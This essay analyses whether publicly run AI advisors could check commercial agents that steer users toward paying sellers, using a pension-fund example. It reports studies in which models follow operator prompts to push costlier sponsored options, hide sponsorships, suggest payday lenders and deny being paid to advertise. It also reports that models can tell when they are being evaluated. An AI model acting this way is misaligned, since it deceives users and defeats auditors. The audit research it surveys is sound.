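# Publicly run AI advisors as a check on commercial AI agents

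## What a public AI advisor is

AI agents are programs that take a request in ordinary language, search for options and often carry out the choice. People use them to book flights and compare insurance, and a worker starting a new job might ask one to pick a pension fund. Suppose the search leaves two funds that hold much the same shares and earn 5% a year before fees. Fund A charges 0.2% a year and Fund B charges 1%. Savings of $50,000 left alone for thirty years would grow to about $204,000 in Fund A and $162,000 in Fund B. Few people can work that out from two brochures, which is a good reason to ask an agent.

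The answer may depend on who pays the agent's operator. If the operator sells advertising, as OpenAI began to do in ChatGPT in 2026, Fund B can buy a place beside the answer, and its higher fees give it more to spend on ads. A sales commission creates a more direct incentive. If B pays the operator $300 for each new saver and A pays nothing, the operator's income depends on which fund the saver chooses. A worker's $20 monthly subscription brings in the same amount with either fund, but a company can easily charge the user and collect from B too. If taxpayers or donors pay, no seller's money is involved, though a government may still have its own reasons to prefer one fund, such as wanting savers to hold its bonds.

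A *commercial agent* is an AI assistant run for profit that recommends products or buys them for a user. The commission gives its operator a *conflict of interest*, a situation in which the advisor earns more when the user takes an option that is worse for them. This may lead to *steering*, in which the agent moves the worker toward B because B pays. Proof that a company takes commissions isn't proof that it steers, because its agent can still recommend A. A bad recommendation doesn't prove steering either, because an agent whose operator has no conflict can recommend B by mistake.

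A *public AI advisor* is an AI service that a government body or nonprofit runs to advise individuals, and that takes no income from the sellers it discusses. The last condition matters as much as the others because a ministry that charged pension funds to appear in its agent's advice would have the same conflict of interest as a private company.

Two older tools deal with conflicted advice without any new service. One is the *default*, the option a person gets by making no choice. Many workers never pick a pension fund, so their money goes where the employer or the state decides. An agent can also be a default if it comes installed on a phone. The other tool is *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to act in the client's interest and to avoid or disclose conflicts. Trustees and lawyers owe this duty to the people they serve. If the agent's operator owed it to the worker, the operator would have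 to refuse the $300 or at least tell the worker about it.

### Three things that go by the name of public AI

Most writers on "public AI" mean something broader than an advisor. *An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines it as AI models that are open to the public and that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. *White Paper on Public AI* (Sieker, Tarkowski and colleagues, 2025) treats publicness as a matter of degree that depends on how open a system is, what purpose it serves and who controls it. The projects that fit these descriptions differ a lot in what they could do for the worker with the pension question.

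Some are publicly trained language models, the systems that generate a chatbot's replies. *Trust Issues* (Schneier on Security, 2024) recounts that the research collaboration BigScience developed BLOOM in 2022 on public computing infrastructure, and that Singapore's government built SEA-LION for the languages of Southeast Asia. Swiss public institutions built Apertus. But a model can't advise anyone until someone connects it to current data on funds, tests its answers, puts it in an app and takes responsibility for its mistakes. If a company does all this with an openly released public model and then takes commissions, the public has paid for the model behind a commercial agent.

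A public body can also run the service itself and buy the model. Governments already do this with their chatbots, which typically run on commercial products from a few global technology firms, according to *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable* (2026). Writers on public AI disagree about whether such a service counts as public. Vincent and colleagues accept that some versions of public AI may use privately developed models. Bruce Schneier, a security technologist at Harvard, and the data scientist Nathan Sanders rejected using such models in *On the Need for an AI Public Option* (2023), because a government that licenses a model can't see in detail how the company trained it or control the training.

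The objection seems weaker to me when the question is who profits from advice than it does for AI policy at large. The supplier's fee doesn't change when the worker picks B. A supplier could in principle train a model to favor its own products or its partners', and the public operator might not notice. But the operator can test for that and change suppliers.

The British government's GOV.UK Chat first ran on the technology behind ChatGPT and later moved to Anthropic's Claude, according to Civil Service World's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app*.

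GOV.UK Chat also belongs to a third kind of project, chatbots that only explain government services. It launched officially in May 2026 inside the government's phone app, where it replaces a search through some 80,000 pages of official guidance. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) reports that more than 7,800 people asked it over 15,000 questions in the weeks after a quiet release in March. Testers found it useful for subjects including retirement planning and the State Pension. But the same announcement lists as a safeguard that it "does not attempt to provide advice", and it draws only on GOV.UK guidance. The worker could use it to learn how the State Pension works, but not whether to take Fund A or Fund B. The American portal America.gov also offered only information when it opened in September 2026.

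GOV.UK Chat is limited here by its remit rather than its model, which commercial products also use. So of the three kinds of project, only a publicly run service could compete with a commercial shopping or finance agent, and only if its remit covers private products. It could use a bought model or a publicly trained one.

South Korea's "AI for All" program is publicly funded, but its agents are better described as subsidized commercial agents than as public AI advisors. The program is due to launch on December 15, 2026, and will give every citizen free agents, according to The Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026). Besides explaining government services, the agents are to make reservations and payments, and the one from the telecom company KT will cover finance and shopping, according to Nam's *Korea to provide free AI agents for all citizens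 through messenger, texts* (2026). The state chose the operators from six applicants and is supplying 512 advanced Nvidia processors this year, with support for running costs to follow, according to Nam's *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public* (2026). But the operators are groups of companies led by KT, SK Telecom and the messaging firm Kakao, and KT plans to expand its service into a marketplace, which would give it an obvious way to earn from sellers.

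### Two meanings of "benchmark"

Supporters of a public AI advisor often say it would serve as a benchmark for private ones. "Benchmark" here refers to two mechanisms, and an advisor could succeed at one while failing at the other.

In one sense, the benchmark is a competitor that users can switch to. The worker notices, or hears from a colleague, that the commercial agent keeps recommending expensive funds, and switches to the public advisor. If enough customers do the same, the commercial operator has a reason to stop steering them. This works only if the public advisor is nearly as good and as convenient as the commercial agents, and if people are willing to switch. Vincent and colleagues say that failing the first condition is perhaps the biggest risk of public AI, which may become irrelevant if it isn't at least competitive with private options.

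In the other sense, the benchmark is a *yardstick*, a reference against which someone measures advice. A regulator could put the same thousand pension questions to the public advisor and to every large commercial agent, then publish how much more the commercial picks would cost in fees. This can have an effect without anyone switching to the public advisor, which might have few users and a clumsy app. But its recommendations must be good, because a poor yardstick would make steered advice look normal. Somebody must also have the means to run the comparison and a reason to act on it. The comparison works better for questions about fees on two similar funds than for questions that are largely a matter of taste, such as which sofa suits a living room.

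Schneier and Sanders have described public AI both as a rival to private services and as a yardstick for them. In *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), they want government to provide a "competitive baseline" that private products must match or beat "to win business", which describes a rival. An earlier essay, *Public AI as an Alternative to Corporate AI*, has public AI set "an implicit standard" for private services, which is closer to a yardstick. Vincent and colleagues likewise write of a floor for AI services. None of these texts says much about how the standard would influence private firms if users kept using those firms' services.

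### Where the idea comes from

A *public option* is a publicly provided service that people may choose alongside private ones. Law professors Ganesh Sitaraman and Anne Alstott generalized the term in their 2019 book *The Public Option*. Sitaraman's examples in a 2019 interview with Vanderbilt University include public schools and swimming pools. The Stanford Social Innovation Review adds the American postal service, which offers a cheap basic service alongside private carriers such as UPS. Americans know the phrase mainly from health insurance, where it means a public plan that competes with private insurers and is usually modeled on Medicare, the program for older people. Congress left such a plan out of the 2010 health reform.

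The term "public option" is loosely defined. Suzanne Kahn's Roosevelt Institute report, *The Public Options Tool Kit* (2026), includes direct provision, public insurance, and public financing for private firms that supply a service. By that definition, Korea's subsidized agents are a public option, even though companies run them. The narrower sense, which covers only publicly run services, suits questions about conflicts of interest better because it distinguishes public operators from private ones.

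Sitaraman also had a hand in bringing the idea to AI. In 2019 he, Ben Gansky and Michael Martin called for a public research consortium in a New York Times opinion piece. The phrase "AI public option" gained currency with Schneier and Sanders's 2023 essay, which first appeared in *Foreign Policy*. They compared the AI of the late 2020s to a butler who is present for every conversation and every purchase while secretly working for a corporation. This is the worry about steering, stated before shopping agents were common. Their remedy, however, was a government program to develop models, and they spent little time on what a public service would advise people about. They also doubted that nonprofits could fill the gap, since donors and leaders change and OpenAI had, in their view, effectively abandoned its nonprofit origins. (Schneier has since co-written a Harvard primer, *Policy 101*, that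 counts nonprofit organizations among the bodies that could develop public AI.)

Later proposals mostly kept the emphasis on models and computing power. They also still assumed that private firms would stay in business. *If open source is to win, it must go public* (2025), for example, states explicitly that public AI is not meant to replace private labs.

The idea reached a wider audience in early summer 2026. On May 31 the columnist Ezra Klein published a public agenda for AI in the New York Times. According to an AI-written summary on the blog New Savanna, his proposals included a publicly controlled frontier model, cheaper computing for universities and public agencies, and AI that helps citizens use government services. Around the same time, Senator Bernie Sanders proposed that the public take a 50% stake in the large AI companies. Cappelletti and Kim (2026) reported in *Donald Trump,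 Bernie Sanders and Sam Altman are all talking* that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Sanders he supported public equity but not a 50% stake.

Replies came within days. In *The government has no business in AI*, Nighohossian (2026) answered Klein that government cannot keep pace with technology companies and that a state-built AI "would be obsolete before it was finished". Nathan Sanders and Schneier objected to the senator's plan, arguing that a government that owns shares in AI companies gains a reason to protect their profits. In the pension example, a state that owned half of the commercial operator would collect half the profit on B's $300. Sanders and Schneier proposed taxing the industry and building a public option instead.

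Hardly any of this debate concerned advice on what to buy. Klein's list runs from a public model to help with government services, and an advisor that could tell a worker to avoid Fund B falls between the two. There are three main positions on this kind of advice. The first is to build a public AI advisor, in the hope that it will draw users away from agents that steer them, or at least expose the steering. The second is to leave the agents in private hands but put their operators under a fiduciary duty, so that a company could no longer quietly take money from Fund B for recommending it. The third is to rely on private competition, on the view that a company whose agent picks bad funds will lose its users to one whose agent picks good ones.

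## How commercial incentives change an AI agent's advice

Most language models will favor a paying seller if the company that runs them asks for it. In 2026, researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington tested this on a simulated flight-booking site. Most models recommended the sponsor's ticket more than half the time, although it usually cost about twice as much as the alternative. There is much less evidence about the assistants people actually use. That evidence is mostly about who sees ads, and it doesn't show whether sellers' money changes the answers.

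### How money reaches an answer

Suppose the worker from the pension example asks an agent to choose between the cheap Fund A and the expensive Fund B. If B's manager is willing to pay for an answer that favors B, the agent's operator has several ways to provide one.

The simplest way to change an agent's advice is to give it an instruction. Operators write a system prompt, which the model reads before each conversation and users normally don't see. It takes a minute to add a line asking the model to favor one option, and no longer to remove it before an inspection.

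The operator can also sell places in the search results. An agent seldom looks at the whole market. It sends a query to a search tool and reasons about the short list it gets back. If A isn't on the list, the model can compare the remaining funds fairly and still recommend B. The order of the list matters too. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) cites research in which shopping agents favored products in certain positions and products the platform endorsed. Sellers could also shift market share by rewriting their product descriptions, which requires no deal with the operator.

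Commercial influence is harder to trace when it comes through training. A company could reward a model during training for recommending the company's partners. The preference would then be stored in the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its replies, so an auditor would find no written instruction.

Paid placement does not change the model's answer, because the seller only buys a labeled space near it. A commission on purchases gives the operator a reason to steer the advice, but an operator that collects B's $300 commission still has to write the instruction or rearrange the list. Advertising also gives the operator a reason to steer, though a weaker one. If sellers pay per click, a worker whose question is fully answered has less reason to click on the ad below the answer.

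Qiu and Mei sort commercial influence into four tiers by how hard it is to observe. Promoting a named product is the easiest to spot. Framing a whole category favorably is harder to spot, as is nudging the user toward a particular next step. Slowly changing what the user wants is the hardest. They find that companies and researchers have concentrated on named products, where labels work best.

### Advertising and checkout in the main assistants

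OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on February 9, 2026. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), adults on the Free tier and on Go, the cheapest subscription, see labeled ads below the answer. The company promises that the ads "do not influence the answers ChatGPT gives you". Free users can turn the ads off if they accept fewer messages a day. OpenAI chooses ads based on the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past reactions to ads.

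ChatGPT's advertising business grew quickly, reaching $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of August, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, so this is still less than a dollar per user per year. By October, ads ran in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had bought them, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

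Advertisers on ChatGPT pay per view or per click, and OpenAI's guide for them, *Ads in ChatGPT*, recommends starting with a maximum bid of $3 to $5 a click. They can ask the system to look for people likely to buy, but those billed by the click pay whether or not a sale follows. These ads therefore work differently from the $300 commission, but they do favor sellers with high margins, such as Fund B.

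OpenAI says it keeps ads strictly separate from answers. By its account, as reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026), separate models and code find candidate ads, and an auction sets their placement and price. If that is accurate, Fund B's bid never reaches the model that writes the answer. Outsiders have little evidence for checking this account. Southern's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that even advertisers can't see the queries OpenAI's system writes to match their ads, and that the company has no plans to report on individual prompts.

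In September OpenAI started testing a newer ad format called Sponsored Agents. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes these as agents that a business sponsors and that people can talk to after clicking an ad. A worker who clicked on Fund B's ad could end up discussing pensions with Fund B's own agent.

Other companies had made different choices by May 2026, when Qiu and Mei compared their official documents. Microsoft puts ads below Copilot's answers and adds an "ad voice" that explains how the ad relates to the conversation. Google shows ads above, below and, in some countries, inside AI Overviews, the summaries with its search results. Meta disclosed no paid placement in Meta AI's replies, but it may use people's conversations with the assistant to target ads on its other platforms. Perplexity says advertisers can't pay to appear in its product listings, and Anthropic has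 promised to keep Claude free of ads. Qiu and Mei knew of no publicly documented system that auctions space inside the text of an answer.

Operators can earn commissions when users buy products inside a chat. According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI introduced such purchases in September 2025 with merchants including Etsy, Shopify and Walmart. The company said at the time that merchants would pay it a small fee on each completed purchase and that the fee wouldn't affect which products ChatGPT showed. Qiu and Mei list similar features from Google, Microsoft and Perplexity but don't give commission rates. If rates differ between sellers, an operator has a reason to favor those that pay more. Even a uniform percentage gives it a reason to favor expensive products.

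### What models do when an operator asks them to favor sponsors

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots*, tested what happens when an operator uses the system prompt to promote sponsors. They had each model play the assistant on a flight-booking website, helping a user who wanted to fly from New York to Mumbai. The model saw two flights, one on an ordinary airline for $500 to $699 and one on a sponsoring airline for $1,200 to $1,500, about $750 more on average. One version of the system prompt read, "Try to guide customers towards purchasing flights from our sponsoring partners". The researchers chose the sponsors at random for each trial so that a model's bias toward a particular airline couldn't explain the result. They tested 23 models from the Grok, GPT, Gemini, Claude, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama families, with 100 trials for each combination of model, reasoning mode and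 type of user.

Eighteen of the 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time. Two rewordings of the instruction made no significant difference.

The choice between two flights was one of seven conflicts of interest in the study. In others, the user had already picked an airline, needed help with a math problem, or was short of money while the sponsors were payday lenders. The table shows how often, in percent, four of the models acted in the sponsor's favor. Ranges cover different users and reasoning modes, and rows with an asterisk count only replies that mentioned the sponsor's flight.

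| What the model did | GPT-5.1 | Grok 4.1 Fast | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended the expensive sponsored flight | 50 | 83 | 37 | 28 |
| Raised a sponsor's flight after the user had chosen another | 81–94 | 100 | 66–93 | 56–90 |
| Described the sponsor's flight more favorably* | 18–51 | 93–97 | 3–34 | 0–4 |
| Didn't disclose the sponsorship* | 81–99 | 35–38 | 65–74 | 95–100 |
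| Left out the price* | 0–9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Promoted a paid study service while solving a math problem | 0 | 47 | 39 | 25 |
| Suggested a payday lender to someone short of money | 71 | over 60 | over 60 | 0–1 |

(For Claude's second row, the paper's text gives lower figures than its table, 28% and 50%.)

A single steering score would hide how much each model's behavior varied between tests. Claude had the lowest rate in the first row and almost never suggested a payday lender, but when it mentioned a sponsor's flight, it nearly always failed to disclose the sponsorship. GPT-5.1 never advertised to the math students, yet it recommended the payday lenders in 71% of cases. The instruction in that test asked for promotion only "when you believe it is necessary for the user's benefit", which made it easy not to advertise.

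Wu and colleagues detected no false statements about cost, duration or stops in replies to users who had already chosen an airline. The models favored sponsors through emphasis and omission, which a rule against false claims wouldn't catch. (Another model, GPT-4o, did the classifying, so these rates carry some error of their own.)

On average, the models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well-off, such as neurosurgeons and senior attorneys, and to 49% of users who seemed poorer, such as fast food and warehouse workers. The gap was 62 points for DeepSeek-R1. For Gemini 3 Pro, the paper reports a gap of 47 points in one place and 57 in another. The expensive flight was no better, so wealth was no reason to recommend it, even though an extra $750 hurts a surgeon less. The well-off users were flying to concerts and holidays, while the poorer ones had an urgent problem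 with a landlord or a relative, so some of the gap may be a response to the emergency.

Letting the models reason before answering didn't solve the problem. It reduced sponsored recommendations to poorer users by 9 points, but the margin of error was 10.5 points, so the true effect could be zero. It increased sponsored recommendations to well-off users by 17.5 points.

In a further experiment the researchers told the models the user's wealth and the size of the commission, and fitted an equation to the choices:

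log-odds of recommending the sponsor = α + β × (p − s)/w + γ × r × s

Here s is the sponsor's price, p the other airline's price, w the user's wealth and r the commission rate. The first term, α, measures a model's general tendency to follow the instruction. The second measures how much it responds to the user's extra cost as a share of their wealth, and the third how much it responds to the company's commission. Most models had a moderate to high α and gave some weight to the user's cost. They responded less consistently to the commission, partly because some already recommended the sponsor nearly every time, so a higher commission could barely raise that rate. When the user could afford only the cheaper ticket, the models still recommended the more expensive one 21% of the time.

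The instruction therefore affected the advice more than the size of the payment did. A cap on commissions might discourage operators from writing such an instruction, but it would probably have little effect on a model already given one.

An instruction to act only in the customer's interest made most models recommend the sponsor less, though many still did so some of the time. With the instruction, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini recommended the sponsor more, often in more than 90% of trials. An operator that wants its agent to be loyal to customers therefore has to test whether the instruction works.

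The study's main limit is that the researchers wrote the incentive into the prompt themselves, so their rates measure what models do when an operator asks for favoritism, not how often real operators ask. One could also object that the models were only doing their job, like a shop assistant whose manager wants a brand promoted. Wu and colleagues reply that they phrased the instruction as a suggestion and that some models often overrode it. That reply is fair with regard to the models, but it also shifts much of the responsibility to the operator. The $750 gap is also unusually large, and a traveler who checked one other website would notice it, whereas a fee difference of 0.8 percentage points is much easier to miss.

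### Whether users notice

Users could protect themselves if they recognized paid content and discounted it. Tang, Sun and colleagues tested this in *Ads That Talk Back* with a chatbot that worked ads into its answers. In one example, a user asks for code for a portfolio website and the chatbot includes a link to LinkedIn. They divided 179 people into six groups of about 30. Three groups used GPT-3.5 and three used GPT-4o. For each model, one group saw no ads, one saw unlabeled ads and one saw ads with a disclosure. None of the participants knew beforehand that the chatbot might advertise.

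Only 51.7% noticed the disclosure, which matches 30 of the 58 people in the two groups that had one. With so few people, the true share could be anywhere from about 39% to 65%. Two participants clicked on the disclosure. One asked the chatbot whether anyone was paying it to advertise, and it answered no.

Participants found GPT-4o more helpful with ads than without, and they viewed the advertised products most favorably when GPT-4o promoted them without a label. GPT-3.5 worked the ads in more clumsily, and one participant complained about it. Both models are old now, but the comparison suggests that better models are better at advertising. The results don't apply directly to ChatGPT's ads, which sit in a separate box below the answer. They are more relevant to an agent whose operator quietly asks it to favor Fund B, since the user then has even less to notice.

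### Evidence from deployed services

The largest academic study of live assistant ads so far is *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads* (August 2026), by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. They created 91 simulated accounts that differed in apparent income and race, held more than 127,000 conversations with ChatGPT and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers, according to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*. Accounts with lower apparent incomes were more likely to get ads, whatever their race. This doesn't contradict the flight test, in which richer users got more sponsored recommendations, because that test examined a model's choice between products rather than a company's system for delivering ads.

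*ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026), a study for the marketing firm SE Ranking, analyzed 50,006 American shopping prompts. About a quarter of them brought up an ad, and one ad in seven was for the wrong topic. An irrelevant ad is a nuisance, but it does the user little harm if the answer above it is sound.

Agents that use outside tools are more exposed to advertising. Many connect to these tools through MCP servers, programs that give a model access to a service such as a product search. *Ads for Agents* (2026) measures real ads that such servers place in the results they return to the model. The agent reads these ads before it decides, and the user may never see them. So an agent can read paid content even if the company running it takes no money from sellers. But an ad in the agent's input doesn't prove that the agent followed it.

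None of this evidence shows that a major assistant recommends worse products because sellers pay. That could still be happening, because studies of who sees ads wouldn't detect a slant in the answers.

### How to measure steering

Economists had a similar problem with human financial advisers, whose meetings with clients are private. For *The Market for Financial Advice: An Audit Study* (2012), Sendhil Mullainathan, Markus Noeth and Antoinette Schoar trained people to pose as clients and visit advisers in the Boston area with different portfolios. Some of these clients had been chasing recent high returns, which benefits an adviser who earns money from trades and expensive funds. Others held low-fee index funds, which leave such an adviser little to earn. The advisers tended to encourage the return-chasers. They also pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even to clients whose money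 was already in low-fee, well-diversified funds. The index-fund portfolio makes the study convincing because a disinterested adviser would have had little reason to change it.

The same method is cheaper with AI agents because a tester can ask the same question hundreds of times, varying one detail. Qiu and Mei define commercial influence as the probability that the agent picks a product when a commercial intervention is in place, minus the probability that it picks the product without one. If an agent recommends Fund B in 70% of conversations when B pays and in 40% when nobody pays, the influence is 30 percentage points.

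Models have preferences that nobody paid for, so the 40% matters as much as the 70%. *Auditing Preferences for Brands and Cultures in LLMs* (Rienecker, Mpofu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek with more than 2,000 ordinary questions on ten topics, such as airlines and running shoes. The questions were written for different kinds of users, including bargain hunters and people who care most about convenience. GPT and Gemini markedly favored American brands for every kind of user. A tester who found an agent recommending an American airline too often might therefore blame a sponsor when the cause was the training data.

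Only the operator can test how a seller's payment affects an agent's advice by removing the payment and asking the same question again. Outsiders can instead compare the agent's answers before and after a seller signs a deal, or compare them with the answers of another agent that has no deal. The simplest method is to compare the agent's pick with the cheapest product that meets the same need.

Suppose a tester compares the price of the agent's pick with the price of the cheapest equivalent for 400 queries. The agent's picks cost $12 more on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of $60. The standard error, which measures how far the average might be off by chance, is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of queries, or $60 / 20 = $3. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, from roughly $6 to $18, so chance alone is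 an unlikely explanation for the extra cost. With 100 queries, the standard error would be $6 and the interval would run from about zero to $24, which is too wide to support an accusation.

The calculation assumes that the queries are independent, and 40 questions in ten wordings each would give a less certain result than 400 different questions. The average also doesn't show how the extra cost is distributed, since $12 could come from small overcharges on every query or from an extra $240 on one query in twenty. Nor does an extra cost by itself show that the agent is steering users. If an agent with no commercial ties overspends by $9 on the same queries, perhaps because it misreads shipping fees, incentives could explain only the remaining $3. If each average has a standard error of $3, the difference between the two agents has a standard error of about $4, so that $3 could easily be chance.

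### Who sets the right answer

Someone also has to decide which options count as equivalent. This is easy for two funds that hold the same shares, but harder for flights. Arrival times in Wu and colleagues' test differed by up to two and a quarter hours, and some travelers would pay for an earlier arrival, though few would pay $750. For health plans, a tester who counts only price will penalize agents that give good reasons for spending more.

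Testers can avoid part of the problem by choosing questions where one product costs less and is at least as good in every respect that matters. They can also state the user's priorities in the question, such as wanting the cheapest flight with one stop. Testers can judge the answers to such questions with confidence, but the questions cover only some of the advice people ask for. An operator that knew this could give good advice on these questions and steer users on others, where no one can prove that the recommendation was wrong.

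An agent might also recognize when it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran software that detected emissions tests and cut pollution during them, and an operator could write similar code to spot a tester's accounts. The model may also recognize tests without such code. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) found that leading models could tell test conversations from real ones well above chance. If agents behave better when tested, the measured $12 understates what real users pay.

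Auditors usually try to avoid detection by making their tests look like ordinary use. *From Scroll to Sale* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, used accounts with different names and birth dates and a system that scrolled and interacted with videos as a person would. The audit recorded more than 80,000 videos, 30% of them ads. This method is harder to use on AI assistants because they may draw on months of earlier conversations, which a new account doesn't have. Volunteers could donate their real conversations instead, though they would give up some privacy. A regulator could also demand the system prompts and the contracts with sellers, which are the same whether or not the assistant is being tested, but this works only if the operator hands over the real ones.

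### A public tester or a public advisor

Hardly any of this requires a public AI advisor. The yardstick described earlier compares commercial picks with a public advisor's picks, but for index funds or flights a list of prices works as well and contains fewer mistakes. Universities and companies ran the existing studies without a public advisor to compare with. A regulator could do more than they did if the law let it make operators rerun questions with the sponsors removed from the prompt. It could then measure the effect of the incentive directly, which even an excellent public advisor couldn't do from outside.

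A public advisor would be more useful as a reference for questions with no obvious right answer, such as how much insurance a family needs. But if its advice differed from a commercial agent's, someone would still have to establish which was right. An agency that ran the advisor and also graded its competitors would benefit if they failed, so the two jobs probably belong in separate bodies.

The need for measurement is therefore a good argument for a public tester but a weak one for a public advisor. A tester only produces information, however. If it reported that every large commercial agent favored expensive pension funds, a worker would know not to trust those agents but would still have no better source of advice.

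## The case for a public advisor that competes with commercial ones

A public AI advisor would give that worker somewhere else to ask. Its supporters also think commercial agents would have to steer less once people had an alternative, so even those who never used the public service would get better advice. This second benefit is much less certain, and depends on how many people check their agent's recommendations and whether the agent can tell which people do.

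### What supporters propose

The best-known proposals stop just short of proposing a public advisor. In *How public AI can strengthen democracy*, Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) proposed a federal agency that would build AI models and offer them to all American consumers at a reasonable cost, much as another agency runs Medicare. The agency would be about the size of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which had 3,400 staff and a budget of $1.65 billion. Its models would give private firms a "baseline of price, quality, and ethical development practices" to compete with. Sanders and colleagues conceded that quick, strong regulation might make public AI less urgent, but they didn't expect the United States to pass it.

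Their agency might run a basic chatbot, but they would leave "customized digital assistants" to private firms. A private assistant built on a public model could still collect Fund B's $300. To support a public advisor, their argument needs the further step that if public competition improves private models, public competition in advice should improve private advice.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders call public AI complementary to direct regulation. In *A Three-Point Plan for AI Regulation* (2026), they put "building AI that works for everyone" alongside curbs on the power of large technology companies.

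The Public AI Network (2024), a group that campaigns for public investment in AI, wants public AI to be free or sold at cost, and to give everyone services that private firms might price as luxuries, such as medical or legal advice. It says a public option would also set "a dependable price and quality floor", because consumers would always have a decent alternative. The group argues that regulation can slow companies down but doesn't let citizens choose how the technology develops.

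The law professors Sitaraman and Alstott's definition of a public option, which Kahn quotes, requires "an important service at a reasonable cost". In an American Prospect interview about their book, they told the journalist Robert Kuttner that regulation and subsidies may be enough for goods that aren't essential and that a competitive market supplies well. They saw little reason for a public Facebook, because it wasn't clear that the service was important enough. Unlike advice on headphones, advice on pensions, insurance and loans is a good candidate by this test, because mistakes in those areas are expensive and hard to notice.

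They also gave a political reason for public provision. Companies lobby against public services as well as regulations, but people resist cuts to a service they know and use, such as Social Security. A disclosure rule for AI agents would have fewer defenders. Still, Kuttner pointed out that private carriers had persuaded Congress to limit the Postal Service's ability to innovate. AI companies could similarly lobby to stop a public advisor from covering private products.

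*Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents* (Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar, 2025) argues for "agent advocates", AI agents that would act only for the user, as a lawyer acts for a client. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents by default to work like platforms such as Amazon, which stand between buyers and sellers, set the terms on which they meet and take a cut. They also expect users to do less of their own research, which will make it easier for a company to favor its own products or those of sellers who pay. Agent advocates would instead run on the user's own device or an encrypted private server.

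Kapoor and colleagues want governments to support open models and affordable computing power so that small companies can build agent advocates, but they don't ask the state to run these agents itself. Open models alone wouldn't be enough, because someone has to pay to run them, as *If open source is to win, it must go public* argues. Kapoor and colleagues also want regulators to stop platforms from blocking outside agents, which would give users "a real threat of exit". A public advisor would need the same protection, since it couldn't find the cheapest flight if booking sites shut it out.

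Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that their plan has a weakness, because a company that starts out loyal to its users may later find it more profitable to serve sellers. A public body would find that change harder to make if its founding law barred it from taking sellers' money. This is perhaps the best argument for going further than they do.

The way a public advisor pays its staff may also help. Acemoglu, Kremer and Mian argue that firms may be unable to avoid rewarding employees who distort their work to improve whatever the firm measures. Governments often have flatter pay scales, so their employees gain less from doing so. The staff of a public advisor would earn the same whichever fund the worker chose, though they would also earn the same if the advisor were mediocre.

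### Taking over the laboratories

The most extreme version of this position would turn commercial assistants into public ones. In August, Schneier and Sanders (2026) proposed in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the government take over both companies if they fail in the financial markets. Researchers would develop the models in something like the national laboratories, overseen by Congress. The data centers would run like water or electricity utilities, with local or regional owners and strict rules on fees. Executives and investors would get no golden parachutes, and pay would follow the civil service. The models would never take "advertiser money to promote certain brands".

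Two months earlier, the same writers had argued against a public stake in AI companies. They cited Norway, where they believed the state's oil investments had held back climate policy without making the oil companies greener. A public agency that doesn't seek profit would avoid that problem, though it would still have an interest in its own budget.

Nationalizing ChatGPT is attractive for advice on what to buy because the public advisor would start with ChatGPT's users, including people who would never have got around to switching. But the government would then be running the dominant service rather than an alternative to it, and anyone it served badly would depend on the companies that remained private.

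Other writers argue for nationalization on different grounds. Jacobin's *The Case for Nationalizing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that any taxpayer bailout of the industry should bring public ownership, while Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, considers AI too dangerous to leave to its current owners. A paper from Vanderbilt University's *Project on Public Options and Governance* proposes a milder response to an industry crash, in which Congress would convert stranded data centers into a public cloud.

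### How a public advisor could improve advice

The most obvious way a public advisor can put pressure on commercial operators is by drawing away their users, whose future business the operators then lose. Studies of public competitors in Mexico, Uruguay and Chile have examined whether private firms respond to this kind of pressure. Firms have little reason to respond if few users leave. Kapoor and colleagues warn that leaving an agent will be harder than leaving a website, because a new agent will lack what the old one learned from years of conversations. They want rules that let users take their data with them.

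People also have to recognize the better advisor, and those who most need a good one may be the least able to identify it. Alstott and Sitaraman's *Introduction* to a 2021 collection of essays on public options summarizes a similar worry about health insurance: even well-educated people often pick the wrong plan, so a better public plan doesn't solve the problem if people must first work out that it is better.

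However, users can learn from a public advisor without leaving their commercial agent. Sitaraman and Alstott's book distinguishes "competitive" public options from "baseline" ones, according to Jotwell, a journal of legal reviews. A baseline option gives everyone a minimum that they can add to privately. The worker could keep a commercial agent for everyday tasks and ask the public advisor only about the pension. If the public advisor picks Fund A because of the fee, the worker can ask the commercial agent why it didn't, and will know to ask about fees in later decisions. But the worker has to know that the public advisor exists, and Alstott and Sitaraman consider this visibility critical for a public option to serve as a yardstick.

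A public advisor would give regulators a working example of a better agent. Regulators can tell from a list of prices that an agent picks expensive funds, but not that a better agent is feasible. If a public advisor stated every fund's lifetime fees in dollars, companies could hardly argue that doing so was impractical. The Public AI Network expects public developers to work out standards that others then adopt or that governments make compulsory.

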